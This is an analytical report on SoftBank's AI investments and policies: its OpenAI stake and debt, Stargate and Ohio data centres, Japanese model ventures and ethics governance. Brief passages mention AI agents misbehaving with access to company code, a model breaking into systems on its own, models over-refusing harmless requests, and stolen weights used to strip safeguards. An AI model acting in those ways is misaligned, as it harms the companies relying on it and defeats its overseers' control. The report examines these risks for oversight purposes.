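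A low LTV doesn't guarantee ready cash either. If SoftBank Group had to repay the August loan early, its debt and its cash would both fall by $10 billion, so its net debt and LTV would stay the same, but it would have less money for its next bond repayment. It has a separate rule to keep enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments. At the end of June it had ¥2.3 trillion in cash and available credit, against ¥1.5 trillion of bonds due within two years.

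### The case for the bet

SoftBank Group's managers think its debt is modest relative to its holdings. At the June 2026 shareholder meeting, they put it at 10–11% of assets, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). OpenAI's value could also fall by about 41% before the stake was worth less than SoftBank Group paid for it. Management argued on an earnings call, summarised in AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*, that borrowing only covers the time between making new investments and collecting the money from old ones.

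Talk of an AI bubble raises the question of whether OpenAI can earn enough to justify its price. In public, Son has mostly responded by expressing confidence. When he announced the $30 billion investment in February 2026, he called OpenAI "a clear leader" and said he had "strong conviction in its continued growth". The chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, has said more specifically that he expects OpenAI to make money in the long term from business customers, devices and advertising, according to Batycka, in *SoftBank profit miss as OpenAI-driven AI pivot deepens*. These are plausible sources of income, but it isn't clear that they will be large enough. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI faces growing competition from Anthropic and Google and was reportedly behind its highest internal targets.

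At the end of September, SoftBank Group's shares traded 39% below their NAV. Doubts about OpenAI can't fully explain this discount, because even if OpenAI were worth nothing, NAV per share would still be about ¥7,700, against a share price of ¥6,430. Investors must also be discounting something else, such as Arm's high share price, the debt or Son's future decisions.

SoftBank Group publishes two credit ratings, which are far apart, though the agencies use different scales. As of August 2026, the American agency S&P rated it BB+, one step below investment grade, while the Japanese agency JCR rated it A, well within investment grade. JCR's outlook was negative, which means that a downgrade was more likely than an upgrade. S&P had raised its outlook from negative to stable on 16 July, after a surge in Arm's share price pushed SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) down to 13.0%, but by September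 the ratio was back up to 15.9%. A credit rating is an opinion on whether lenders will be repaid, and SoftBank Group could lose tens of billions of dollars on OpenAI and still repay all its bonds.

### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown in frontier AI could mean laboratories wait longer to train or release more capable models, by choice or because governments require it. This would first affect SoftBank Group through OpenAI's valuation. A 10% fall from $109.6 billion would be a loss of about $11 billion, or ¥1.7 trillion, before calculating SoftBank Group's share. That is more than SoftBank Group's total loss in July to September 2026.

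Over the weekend of 12–13 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic urged AI companies to develop stronger models more slowly. AI-related shares fell worldwide in response on Monday 14 September, and SoftBank Group's fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo, their steepest drop since 17 July, as Stanciuc reports.

SoftBank Group's shares may also have fallen that day because shareholders were worried about more debt. Bloomberg reported the $11.87 billion loan, and the company was about to meet investors in New York to discuss selling $10–20 billion of junk bonds. This borrowing can't explain why AI shares fell around the world or why chip makers fell most. The calls for a slowdown are a better explanation for the general fall, but the debt may have made SoftBank Group's own fall steeper. Its stake in Arm also exposed it to the drop in chip shares.

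The September fall is fair evidence that investors expect a slowdown to hurt SoftBank Group, but it is a poor measure of how much. A drop of "as much as" 13% is the low point of the day, and the company's shares often move a long way. On 10 November they closed nearly 14% higher before the quarterly results came out, according to Kageyama, and the next morning they fell by as much as 11%. Two weeks after the calls, SoftBank Group's own accounts recorded no damage to OpenAI and still showed the same $45 billion gain.

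SoftBank Group would have much more to fear from OpenAI slowing down alone than from all the leading laboratories slowing together. If OpenAI slowed alone, rivals could overtake it and win its customers, and its valuation would probably suffer badly. In a shared slowdown, OpenAI could keep its position and go on selling its existing models, and it might save money because training new ones is expensive. A shared slowdown could still be costly for SoftBank, because OpenAI's valuation also reflects hopes for far more capable models, and investors might pay less if they expected those models to arrive later.

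Debt makes any delay more expensive. An investor who has paid in cash can wait a few extra years for OpenAI to become profitable, but SoftBank Group has to pay interest in the meantime. It pays more than ¥1 trillion a year in interest on all its debts, and it has to repay or replace the September bank loan within two years. If OpenAI listed on the stock market, SoftBank Group could raise that money more easily by selling shares. If a slowdown postponed the listing, it might have to borrow again or sell something else, perhaps when other AI shares had fallen too.

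## Stargate and SoftBank's other data centres

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of giant data centres for training and running its models. SoftBank Group helped launch it in January 2025 and took responsibility for its finances, but other companies own and finance most of the sites. SoftBank Group's largest project of its own, a campus in Ohio, is not due to provide any computing power until 2028.

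### What the partners announced

President Trump hosted Stargate's launch at the White House. Son and his partners planned to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by the end of 2028, according to TelecomTV's *SoftBank Group puts its money where its AI mouth is*. The founding investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was to be responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The partners aimed to build 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity with the $500 billion.

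Stargate became a name for many separate deals, although this division of roles, with SoftBank raising the money and OpenAI running the data centres, suggests a single company. By September 2025, SoftBank Group was calling it "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" in its *Press Releases*. Each site has its own owner, builder and lenders. OpenAI plans to use every site called Stargate, but SoftBank has not necessarily put money into it.

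### How much a gigawatt is

Developers measure large data centres by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026). Ten gigawatts could power 7.5 million homes, more than Ohio has.

One gigawatt can run roughly 450,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the kind OpenAI began using at its first Stargate site in 2025. A rack of 72 draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and cooling and other equipment add perhaps a fifth to that.

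Stargate's targets of $500 billion and 10 GW imply a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips. At that price, the $64.6 billion that SoftBank Group has invested in OpenAI would pay for only about 1.3 GW, so SoftBank needs lenders and partners to build the full 10 GW.

### Who owns the sites

OpenAI is the intended user of all the American sites in this table.

| Site | Who builds or owns it | SoftBank's part | Latest known status |
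|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe builds it; Oracle supplies the chips | None known | Partly running since 2025; more under construction |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers | Indirect, through its purchase of DigitalBridge | Under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle owns the chips | None known | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Developer | Construction began by September 2025; opening planned for 2026 |
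| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Developer, through SB Energy | Leased to OpenAI |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Owner and operator, through SB Energy | Leased to OpenAI; first capacity due in 2028 |
| France | SoftBank Group's project | Developer | Announced |

Abilene was the first Stargate site. Crusoe, a data centre developer, puts up the buildings, and Oracle fills them with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. The campus was still expanding in August 2026, when it led the $89.5 billion of data centre construction under way in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.

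Oracle has a similar role in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 that site could have as much computing power as 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022.

*Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that construction in Shackelford County was well underway by October 2026. In November the state approved 620 gas engines for the campus, totalling about 2.6 GW. The previous permit covered less than half of the power the campus needs.

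SoftBank has an indirect link to Shackelford County. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $4 billion for DigitalBridge, which manages about $108 billion of infrastructure investments, including Vantage. TelecomTV reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the second half of 2026 and that DigitalBridge would keep its own management. DigitalBridge mostly invests other people's money, so buying it does not make SoftBank the main funder of Vantage's buildings.

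SoftBank has a much larger role in Lordstown and Milam County. The partners said in SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center sites* that these two sites could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. That was roughly a fifth of the nearly 7 GW planned for Stargate at the time of the announcement. SoftBank is developing the Milam County site through SB Energy, a subsidiary that builds power plants and data centres. In January 2026, SoftBank Group and OpenAI each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI leased 1.2 GW in Milam County. It is unclear whether the Lordstown site has opened on schedule.

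### The Ohio campus

In March 2026 SB Energy announced a far larger project near Piketon, in Pike County, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. It planned data centres that could draw 10 GW, along with about as much new power generation. Gas plants would supply 9.2 GW of this, as much as nine nuclear reactors, according to Gulf Times' *SoftBank plans giant Ohio AI data centre powered by gas plants*. The gas plants would cost about $33 billion and be partly backed by money Japan promised in a trade deal with the United States.

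Cost estimates for the data centres themselves vary widely. An early Bloomberg figure was $30–40 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *SoftBank, DOE Back 10GW Ohio AI Data Center and Power Buildout* (2026). By August the New York Times was reporting that the build-out could cost up to $500 billion, according to Nelson in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. The early figure is far too low to include chips for 10 GW, while the later one is consistent with Stargate's cost of $50 billion per gigawatt.

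The campus had no announced customer until 17 August 2026, when OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW for 20 years. That figure counts only the power for computing equipment, which helps explain why it is lower than 10 GW. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres. According to OpenAI (2026), OpenAI will start paying only as each part becomes available. SB Energy therefore has to find the money for construction before it receives any rent.

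SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants worth about $5.5 billion to win it as a tenant, according to 界面's *SB Energy向OpenAI提供55亿美元认股权证，以争取其数据中心租户* (2026), which cites a draft filing for SB Energy's planned stock market listing. SoftBank Group owns part of OpenAI, and OpenAI has the right to buy more of SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that will be its landlord.

Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI chips to the campus and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It is also guaranteeing part of the value of OpenAI's lease. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes how the guarantee works:

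1. It applies if OpenAI fails to pay its rent, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease.
2. The owners can then recover money by finding another tenant or selling the buildings.
3. If this brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia generally pays the difference, up to a total of $105 billion.
4. OpenAI has to reimburse Nvidia for whatever it pays.

The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW and should make borrowing easier for SB Energy, because lenders can rely on Nvidia as well as OpenAI. However, Nvidia is not providing $105 billion for construction, and OpenAI says the project still depends on financing, permits and environmental reviews.

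Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March, but SB Energy did not plan to start construction until October, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). The first buildings may not be on the old uranium site, which has needed a long clean-up. SB Energy's permit applications cover just over 1,000 acres of nearby private land that it has options to buy.

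The project still needed several approvals in late 2026. In July, Ohio's environmental regulator found a water quality application incomplete and asked for more information. Federal agencies aimed to finish key parts of their review in late December. Howland (2026), in *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*, reported that PJM, the regional grid operator, was still planning to study the project in October.

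SB Energy expects the first 0.8 GW of computing capacity in 2028, powered mostly by the existing grid. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction should continue until 2032. The first gas plant in the permit process would supply about 2 GW, less than a quarter of the gas power in the full plan. Its developer hopes to start building in early 2027 and generating electricity in the third quarter of 2028.

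### The plan for France

SoftBank Group is also planning a 5 GW AI data centre project in France, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). If it ran at full power all year, it would use about a tenth as much electricity as France does now. It is unclear how much of the project has land, a grid connection or a customer.

### The $3.7 billion loss on power equipment

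SoftBank Group ordered more power equipment than it turned out to need. In its November 2026 results, it recorded a loss of ¥597.2 billion (about $3.7 billion) after changing its plans for buying generation equipment for American data centres. The loss was equal to more than half of its net loss for July to September. Morningstar reports that analysts had expected a small profit.

The quarter's loss was larger than the previous quarter's profit. SoftBank Group lost ¥768 billion in the half-year to September, after a profit of ¥2,924 billion a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Logs 768-B.-Yen Net Loss for April-Sept* (2026). Its revenue rose 13.3% to ¥4,235 billion over the same period.

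EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) attributes ¥457.0 billion of the equipment loss to advance payments that SoftBank could not recover, and the other ¥140.2 billion to contract changes and settlements with suppliers. SoftBank had paid about ¥1.5 trillion for the equipment by the end of September, so the lost advances were nearly a third of what it had paid. It may get rebates of up to $2.1 billion over ten years if it buys more equipment.

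The buyer was Silver Bands 7, a subsidiary funded by SoftBank Group and Vision Fund 2, according to 界面新闻's *软银调整美国AI数据中心发电设备采购计划，确认5972亿日元损失* (2026). Vision Fund 2, which holds the OpenAI shares, therefore also had money in the turbine orders.

SoftBank Group attributed the loss to the changing needs of its American projects. Goto, the chief financial officer, was more candid, saying the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reconsider whether it had chosen the best. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that SoftBank had reserved more than 13 GW of turbine capacity. That is about 4 GW more than the full gas plan for Ohio and more than six times the capacity of the first plant there.

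SoftBank has given conflicting accounts of whether the loss involves Ohio. According to EconoTimes, its results name the Ohio campus among the projects the equipment was for. But according to Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion as AI Data Centers Turn Out to Be Risky Investment*, the Financial Times reported that SoftBank first linked the loss to projects in Ohio and then called it "completely unrelated". The results and the denial could both be true if SoftBank bought equipment for several projects together and cancelled only orders for other sites.

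The loss is better evidence of hasty buying than of falling demand for computing power. Developers must reserve turbines years in advance, often before they have permits or a tenant, and some of those reservations will turn out to be mistakes. OpenAI still wanted large data centres, since it signed its Ohio lease in the same quarter. Goto's comment that now is not the time to invest aggressively is a clearer sign that SoftBank might slow down. He was responding to falling share prices and more expensive borrowing, which could delay construction even if OpenAI wants the capacity as soon as possible.

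### What the published terms cover

OpenAI plans to use the Ohio campus partly for "frontier training", which makes the terms of its lease relevant to frontier risk. OpenAI's announcement doesn't limit what it may train there or promise to report on the safety of the models. It promises an annual public report, but only on local hiring, community investment, water and energy. According to Data Center Frontier, the conditions that trigger Nvidia's guarantee concern missed payments and insolvency, not safety.

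The announcement also does not mention the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run it without the laboratory's monitoring and try to train away its safeguards. SB Energy will operate the buildings, so its staff and contractors could affect security even if OpenAI controls all the software.

These omissions are only weak evidence about what the lease contains. OpenAI wrote the announcement largely for people in Ohio, who have good reason to ask about jobs, water and electricity bills. Data centre contracts often include security rules, and OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to protect its models. SB Energy's draft filing for its stock market listing is more likely to contain such details than a press announcement. The lease is less likely to limit training, since landlords don't normally decide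 what their tenants compute.

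## The Japanese ventures

SB OAI Japan, SoftBank's joint venture with OpenAI, sells OpenAI's technology. SoftBank's other AI ventures in Japan train models that are well behind the frontier. SB Intuitions trains Japanese-language models, and Noetra is using public money to develop AI for robots. Noetra's core members are SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda.

### SB OAI Japan and Crystal intelligence

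On 3 February 2025, Son and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to sell AI agents to large Japanese companies. SoftBank Group (2025) said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own companies. A joint venture would sell a customised service, then spelled "Cristal intelligence", to other companies in Japan. Under the agreement, SoftBank Group's companies would also get priority access in Japan to OpenAI's newest models.

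The plan made SoftBank Group a major customer of a company it partly owns. Its spending would add to OpenAI's revenue, which helps support the valuation behind SoftBank Group's own profits. But at $3 billion a year, SoftBank Group would need more than 21 years to spend as much on OpenAI's products as it has on OpenAI's shares. It is unclear how much it has spent on the products so far.

The venture, SB OAI Japan, started on 5 November 2025. OpenAI and a holding company called C Holdings each own half, according to SoftBank Group (2025). SoftBank Corp. owns 51% of C Holdings, and SoftBank Group owns 49%. The partners planned from the start for SoftBank Corp. to consolidate the venture. SoftBank Corp.'s AI ethics policy covers it.

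Crystal intelligence, as the partners now spell it, combines OpenAI's business products with services that fit them to a customer's data and computer systems. It is not a new model. In February 2026 the venture began building it on Frontier, an OpenAI platform for creating and managing AI agents. The venture's engineers work with the customer's staff to choose tasks for the agents, connect them to company systems, set security rules and keep everything running, according to SoftBank's *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026).

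At the 2025 event, Altman said a company might want an agent with as much context, information and power as an employee, including access to the company's code (SoftBank, 2025). This would make agents more useful but also more dangerous if they misbehave, because an agent that can edit a company's software could break it or open it to attackers. SB OAI Japan's engineers can reduce this risk by limiting which systems an agent can reach. They have much less influence over how the underlying model behaves, because OpenAI trains it.

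SoftBank Corp. is the first user. In 2025 it planned to automate more than 100 million workflows with the service, and by November the group had made about 2.5 million custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. An employee can make a custom GPT in minutes without training a model, so the count is a poor measure of how much work the group has automated.

In February 2026 SoftBank Corp. was still testing Frontier internally, although an OpenAI executive said the two companies had put some agent workflows into use. The companies aimed to offer Crystal intelligence to other businesses before the end of the year. It is unclear whether any outside customer was using it by late 2026.

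### The cybersecurity service

The venture has had outside customers for a different product, "Patching as a Service", which uses OpenAI's models to find and fix security flaws. SoftBank and OpenAI announced it on 16 June 2026 for about 3,000 companies that support critical infrastructure such as airports and power systems. Son called Japan's vulnerability "a crisis" and compared AI-driven attacks to machine guns replacing rifles, according to ABC News' *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026). SoftBank (2026) said SoftBank Corp. had first tried OpenAI's cybersecurity technology on its own systems.

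SoftBank (2026) described the full service a month later:

1. The AI reads a customer's source code and looks for flaws. Where necessary, the service also tests whether an attacker could exploit them in a live system.
2. It simulates attacks from outside, to find weaknesses that may be hard to see in the code.
3. The customer gets a report that ranks the flaws, and specialists advise on how to fix them.
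4. The service creates patches, tests them in a simulated copy of the system and then deploys them.

People still carry out the last step, according to *SoftBank's OpenAI patching service targets 3,000 firms* (de Looper, 2026). This precaution is sensible because a bad patch could shut down a power system as effectively as an attack.

Early assessments found about 280 potential flaws per 10 million lines of code, a quarter of them classed as high-risk. SoftBank did not say how many turned out to be real. One customer, an unnamed trading company, received its report in two days, whereas earlier assessments of the same system had taken about two months a year. This is encouraging, although SoftBank chose which customer comments to publish. SoftBank planned to assign about 1,000 people to the service.

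The service is a practical response to one kind of frontier risk, the misuse of AI by outside attackers. It might also limit the damage from a model that tried to break into other systems by itself, since those systems would have fewer flaws to exploit. But it doesn't test whether OpenAI's models are safe, and it gives them access to the code of some of Japan's most important companies.

### SB Intuitions and Sarashina

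SB Intuitions, SoftBank Corp.'s laboratory, trains its Sarashina models from scratch. This table lists some of them by number of parameters, or weights. The figures come from the company's releases, SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* and SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2.2-3B*.

| Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-70B | 70 billion | Released in August 2024 |
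| Sarashina2-8x70B | 400 billion | Released in November 2024 for non-commercial use |
| Sarashina | 460 billion | Completed in fiscal 2024; used to train smaller models |
| Sarashina mini | 70 billion | Sold to companies since November 2025 |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | About 3 billion | Available to download |

Hironobu Tamba, who ran SB Intuitions until February 2026, describes the 460-billion-parameter model as a "teacher". It is too slow and expensive for everyday business use, so it generates training data for smaller "student" models such as Sarashina mini. Tamba planned to combine several specialised 70-billion-parameter models into a stronger teacher, as a step towards a model with about a trillion parameters.

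Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability. SB Intuitions made Sarashina2-8x70B, for example, by expanding its 70-billion-parameter model into a "mixture of experts", a design that normally uses only some of the parameters for each word. The new model scored highest on several Japanese tests, according to SB Intuitions (2024), but the company ran those tests itself. It also released the model without training it to follow instructions, so the model was unsuitable as a chatbot.

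A more recent comparison appears in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026). It includes JamC-QA, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Japan that SB Intuitions developed:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sarashina, 3 billion parameters | 57.8% |
| llm-jp, 13 billion parameters | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B after further training | 38.3% or 53.1%, depending on the method |

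The scores are consistent with a sample of 128 questions. With so few questions, Sarashina's lead over the other Japanese model could be luck, but its lead over the original OpenAI model is too large for that. So a small model can beat a larger American one on Japanese facts if its developers concentrate on them. The result does not show that Sarashina is near the frontier, because GPT-OSS-20B was never one of OpenAI's best models and the test doesn't measure skills such as programming or scientific reasoning.

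SoftBank's own staff already used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Tamba admits their first feedback on Sarashina mini was "tough". SB Intuitions then updated the model almost every week, and Tamba says satisfaction improved.

SoftBank Corp. does not expect Sarashina to replace foreign models. Under its "multi-LLM strategy", customers can use foreign models for general work and Sarashina for confidential data or tasks that need detailed knowledge of Japanese law and business. To illustrate the risk of relying on foreign AI, Tamba describes a factory that has to stop when another country changes its laws. SoftBank Corp. uses the term "sovereign AI" for models and data centres under Japanese control. According to SoftBank (2026), the company's domestic cloud uses technology from the American company Oracle, so the independence is only partial.

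Sarashina has practical uses. SoftBank Corp. used it to expand the database behind a Japanese government website for businesses, according to SB Intuitions' *"Sarashina" Utilized to Support Database Expansion for "G-Biz Portal"* (2026). SoftBank Corp. also built Sarashina into its AI model for running telecoms networks, according to SoftBank (2025). It is developing industry-specific models with the drug company Chugai and the bank Mizuho.

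SB Intuitions does not appear to have published tests of its models for dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it began joint safety research with NICT, Japan's national institute for communications technology. They plan to develop methods for aligning models with human values and measuring their safety, as well as filters that block inappropriate inputs and outputs. NICT (2026) lists the risks as false statements, inappropriate language and copyright infringement. These are reasonable priorities for a company that sells Japanese business software, but the research would need to go further if Sarashina approached the frontier.

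### Noetra

Tamba left SB Intuitions in February 2026 for a larger role at SoftBank Corp., according to SB Intuitions' *Announcement of Change in Representative Director* (2026). By July he was running Noetra, which he called a "last chance" for Japan to matter in AI (Stan, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*, 2026).

Noetra has 44 investors, including the car maker Honda, several big banks and SoftBank Corp.'s competitor Rakuten. TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026) describes SoftBank as the leader of the project, but it is unclear how much of the company SoftBank Corp. owns. SoftBank Corp. also supplies Noetra with computing infrastructure.

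The economy ministry selected Noetra for support on 30 June 2026 and will provide ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years. Noetra will work with a national research institute, AIST, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. On the same day, Anthropic said that the US government had lifted the export controls that had stopped it from offering its model Claude Fable 5. The episode gives some support to Tamba's worry that Japanese companies could suddenly lose access to foreign AI.

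Noetra plans to work in stages, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026):

- **From fiscal 2026:** a language model that can reason and follow instructions in Japanese.
- **By fiscal 2028:** a model that handles text, images, video and sound together.
- **Towards fiscal 2030:** a model that understands space and other physical properties well enough for use in the real world, for example in robots.

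In April 2026, Nikkei Asia reported plans for a first model with a trillion parameters, according to labindex's *SB Intuitions*. Noetra will begin on computers run by Japanese providers. It also plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at a new site in Sakai, near Osaka, from June 2028.

*Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government pays the grant in instalments, and that later payments depend on how development progresses. Reports on the grant mention no requirement to test for dangerous capabilities or meet a safety standard, although the full terms may include one. The ministry could add one fairly easily, because it already has to review Noetra's work before paying more.

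Noetra must also follow Japan's revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act when it releases its models to Japanese companies, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). The act restricts exports of sensitive technology. It could help keep a powerful model from people who would misuse it, but a model that complies with export rules can still be unsafe for the companies that use it.

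### Does SoftBank have a frontier laboratory?

SoftBank has a laboratory, but not a frontier one. No developer in its portfolio is both under its control and at the frontier.

| Developer | SoftBank's control | Its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Minority stake of about 13% | At the frontier |
| SB Intuitions | Wholly owned by SoftBank Corp. | Good at Japanese, behind the frontier overall |
| Noetra | One of four core members; size of stake unclear | First model due from fiscal 2026 |

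It is hard to estimate how many months or years Sarashina is behind without scores for its largest model and the best American models on the same difficult tests. Indirect evidence suggests the gap is large. SoftBank's staff found Sarashina mini disappointing compared with ChatGPT and Gemini. Noetra, which has far more public money, focuses on manufacturing partly because American and Chinese companies are becoming harder to catch in the most advanced models, according to 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report.

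Noetra will also have much less computing power than OpenAI. Stan puts Noetra's planned data centre, which opens in 2028, at 140 megawatts. SoftBank's Ohio campus alone should give OpenAI an initial 800 megawatts that year, and eventually about ten times as much.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with less money than its American rivals, is the strongest reason to doubt that computing power will decide the competition. If better methods can replace some of the computing power, a Japanese laboratory could catch up faster than one would expect from its budget. Tamba sees DeepSeek's success as support for SB Intuitions' strategy of using one AI to train another. But he says the method needs a powerful teacher model, which still takes a lot of computing power to build.

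SoftBank would have a frontier laboratory if SB Intuitions produced a model that matched the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across a wide range of tasks, such as programming, science and long projects. A record score on a Japanese test would not be enough. SoftBank would also have one if it took control of OpenAI, or if it controlled Noetra and Noetra reached the frontier. Noetra could also lead in robotics while its language models lagged. A model that controls thousands of factory robots would need serious safety testing even if it were poor at mathematics.

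SB Intuitions still matters for SoftBank's role as an investor because its engineers know how to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They could help SoftBank Group ask OpenAI informed questions about training and safety tests. Few other investors have that expertise within their own group. It is unclear whether SoftBank Group uses the expertise this way.

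## What SoftBank's AI policies require, and of whom

SoftBank Corp. and 80 affiliated companies follow an AI ethics policy that sets no limit on how capable a model may become and requires no tests for catastrophic risks. SoftBank Group has broader but looser rules for its own staff and subsidiaries. None of these policies applies to OpenAI.

### The seven principles

The policy took effect on 12 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and SoftBank Corp. last revised it on 31 July 2026. SoftBank Corp.'s *SoftBank AI Ethics Policy* contains seven principles:

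1. **Human-centred AI.** People should use AI "only as a decision-making aid", and humans should be appropriately involved in its design, development, provision and use.
2. **Fairness.** Staff should pay attention to minorities who may not show up in commonly available data.
3. **Transparency and accountability.** People should be able to understand an AI's results and, when necessary, check the basis for them.
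4. **Safety.** The company will assess risks, restrict the use of AI as necessary and keep monitoring it after launch.
5. **Privacy and security.** The company will protect data and respond promptly to incidents.
6. **Education.** Staff and the public should understand what AI can do and where it fails.
7. **Innovation.** The company will work with industry, universities and government, and make data and technology usable across organisations.

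Most of these are aims that a company could interpret in many ways. Words such as "appropriately" and "as necessary" leave the practical decisions to SoftBank Corp.'s internal rules, guidelines and checklists. The first principle is stricter, because "only" seems to rule out AI that makes decisions by itself.

The safety principle comes closest to addressing frontier risk. In it, SoftBank Corp. promises to strive for AI that does not threaten anyone's life, liberty, dignity or property. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus would clearly fall short of that, but the policy includes no way to find out whether a model could give such help.

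### How SoftBank Corp. checks an AI service

Tadashi Iida, SoftBank Corp.'s Chief AI Governance Officer, makes the main decisions about AI governance and appoints managers to handle AI risks. He is also the company's chief risk officer and head of information security. According to SoftBank Corp.'s *AI Ethics and Governance*, each department that uses AI is responsible for assessing its own risks and must explain its decisions to the IT Strategy Division, which periodically checks on the department.

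SoftBank Corp. also set up an AI Ethics Committee in April 2024. The committee includes outside experts, but it is more a source of advice than an independent check. It reviews cases in an advisory role, and its chair, Kyoko Hoashi, is a SoftBank Corp. manager in the division that handles AI governance. If AI causes a serious incident, the company's president leads an emergency headquarters, which reports to government ministries when necessary.

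Since December 2024 SoftBank Corp. has sorted its uses of AI into four risk levels: prohibited, high, middle and low. SoftBank Corp.'s *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how a new service goes through the system:

1. While planning the service, staff use a checklist to look for possible risks.
2. They choose a risk level. They consider the categories in the EU's AI Act and whether the service belongs to a sector that the Japanese government treats as high-risk, such as finance, energy, telecoms or healthcare. They also consider how many users and how much revenue they expect.
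3. Before release, they test the service for security flaws and meet specialists in data, law, intellectual property and AI ethics. Executives join the review of high-risk services.
4. After release, the company keeps monitoring the service. For high-risk services it holds a review meeting every few months.

SoftBank Corp. does not release commercial services that fail its quality standards. When AI contributes to important decisions, staff also check whether the design lets a person review or change the result.

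This system is sensible for a company with many uses of AI, because lawyers and executives can concentrate on the services where a mistake would do the most harm. It is weaker on frontier risk, because the risk level depends mainly on where the company uses the AI and how many people it reaches. If SoftBank Corp. replaced the model behind a customer service chatbot with one that could also write working cyberattacks, the sector, number of users and revenue would stay the same, so these criteria would not automatically raise the risk level. Staff might still notice the danger through a checklist or routine monitoring.

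SoftBank Corp. also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. To get one, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it assesses AI risks, deals with them and keeps improving its methods. SoftBank Corp.'s certificate covers only the system behind TASUKI Annotation, a service that prepares data so that generative AI gives better answers. It does not cover SB Intuitions' models or SB OAI Japan's agents. SoftBank Corp. is considering certification for other products, which would be evidence that it manages AI well but not that its models are safe.

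### What the safety tests look for

The Hiroshima Process is a G7 initiative that Japan led in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and companies can report on their compliance by answering a public questionnaire. SoftBank Corp. was one of 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese, that reported in the first round in April 2025. The number had risen to 24 by December 2025, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

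In its answers, SoftBank Corp. describes "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They write hostile prompts by hand and run automatic tests for harmful answers, bias and breaches of privacy. A safety team uses the results to train the model further.

SoftBank Corp. names two papers as a foundation for these tests. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang et al., 2023) collects questions that a responsible model should refuse, and *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) collects harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

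They don't show what the model can do. A model that refuses to attack a computer network may still have the skill, and a user might get it to use that skill with a cleverly worded request. In a dangerous-capability test, by contrast, the testers get the model to cooperate as fully as they can. They might give it a practice network and see how far it breaks in.

SoftBank Corp. described no tests of this kind in its 2025 report. Such tests would probably have found little in SB Intuitions' models, which were well behind the frontier. The report predates SB OAI Japan by almost seven months, so it leaves out the agents that the venture is developing.

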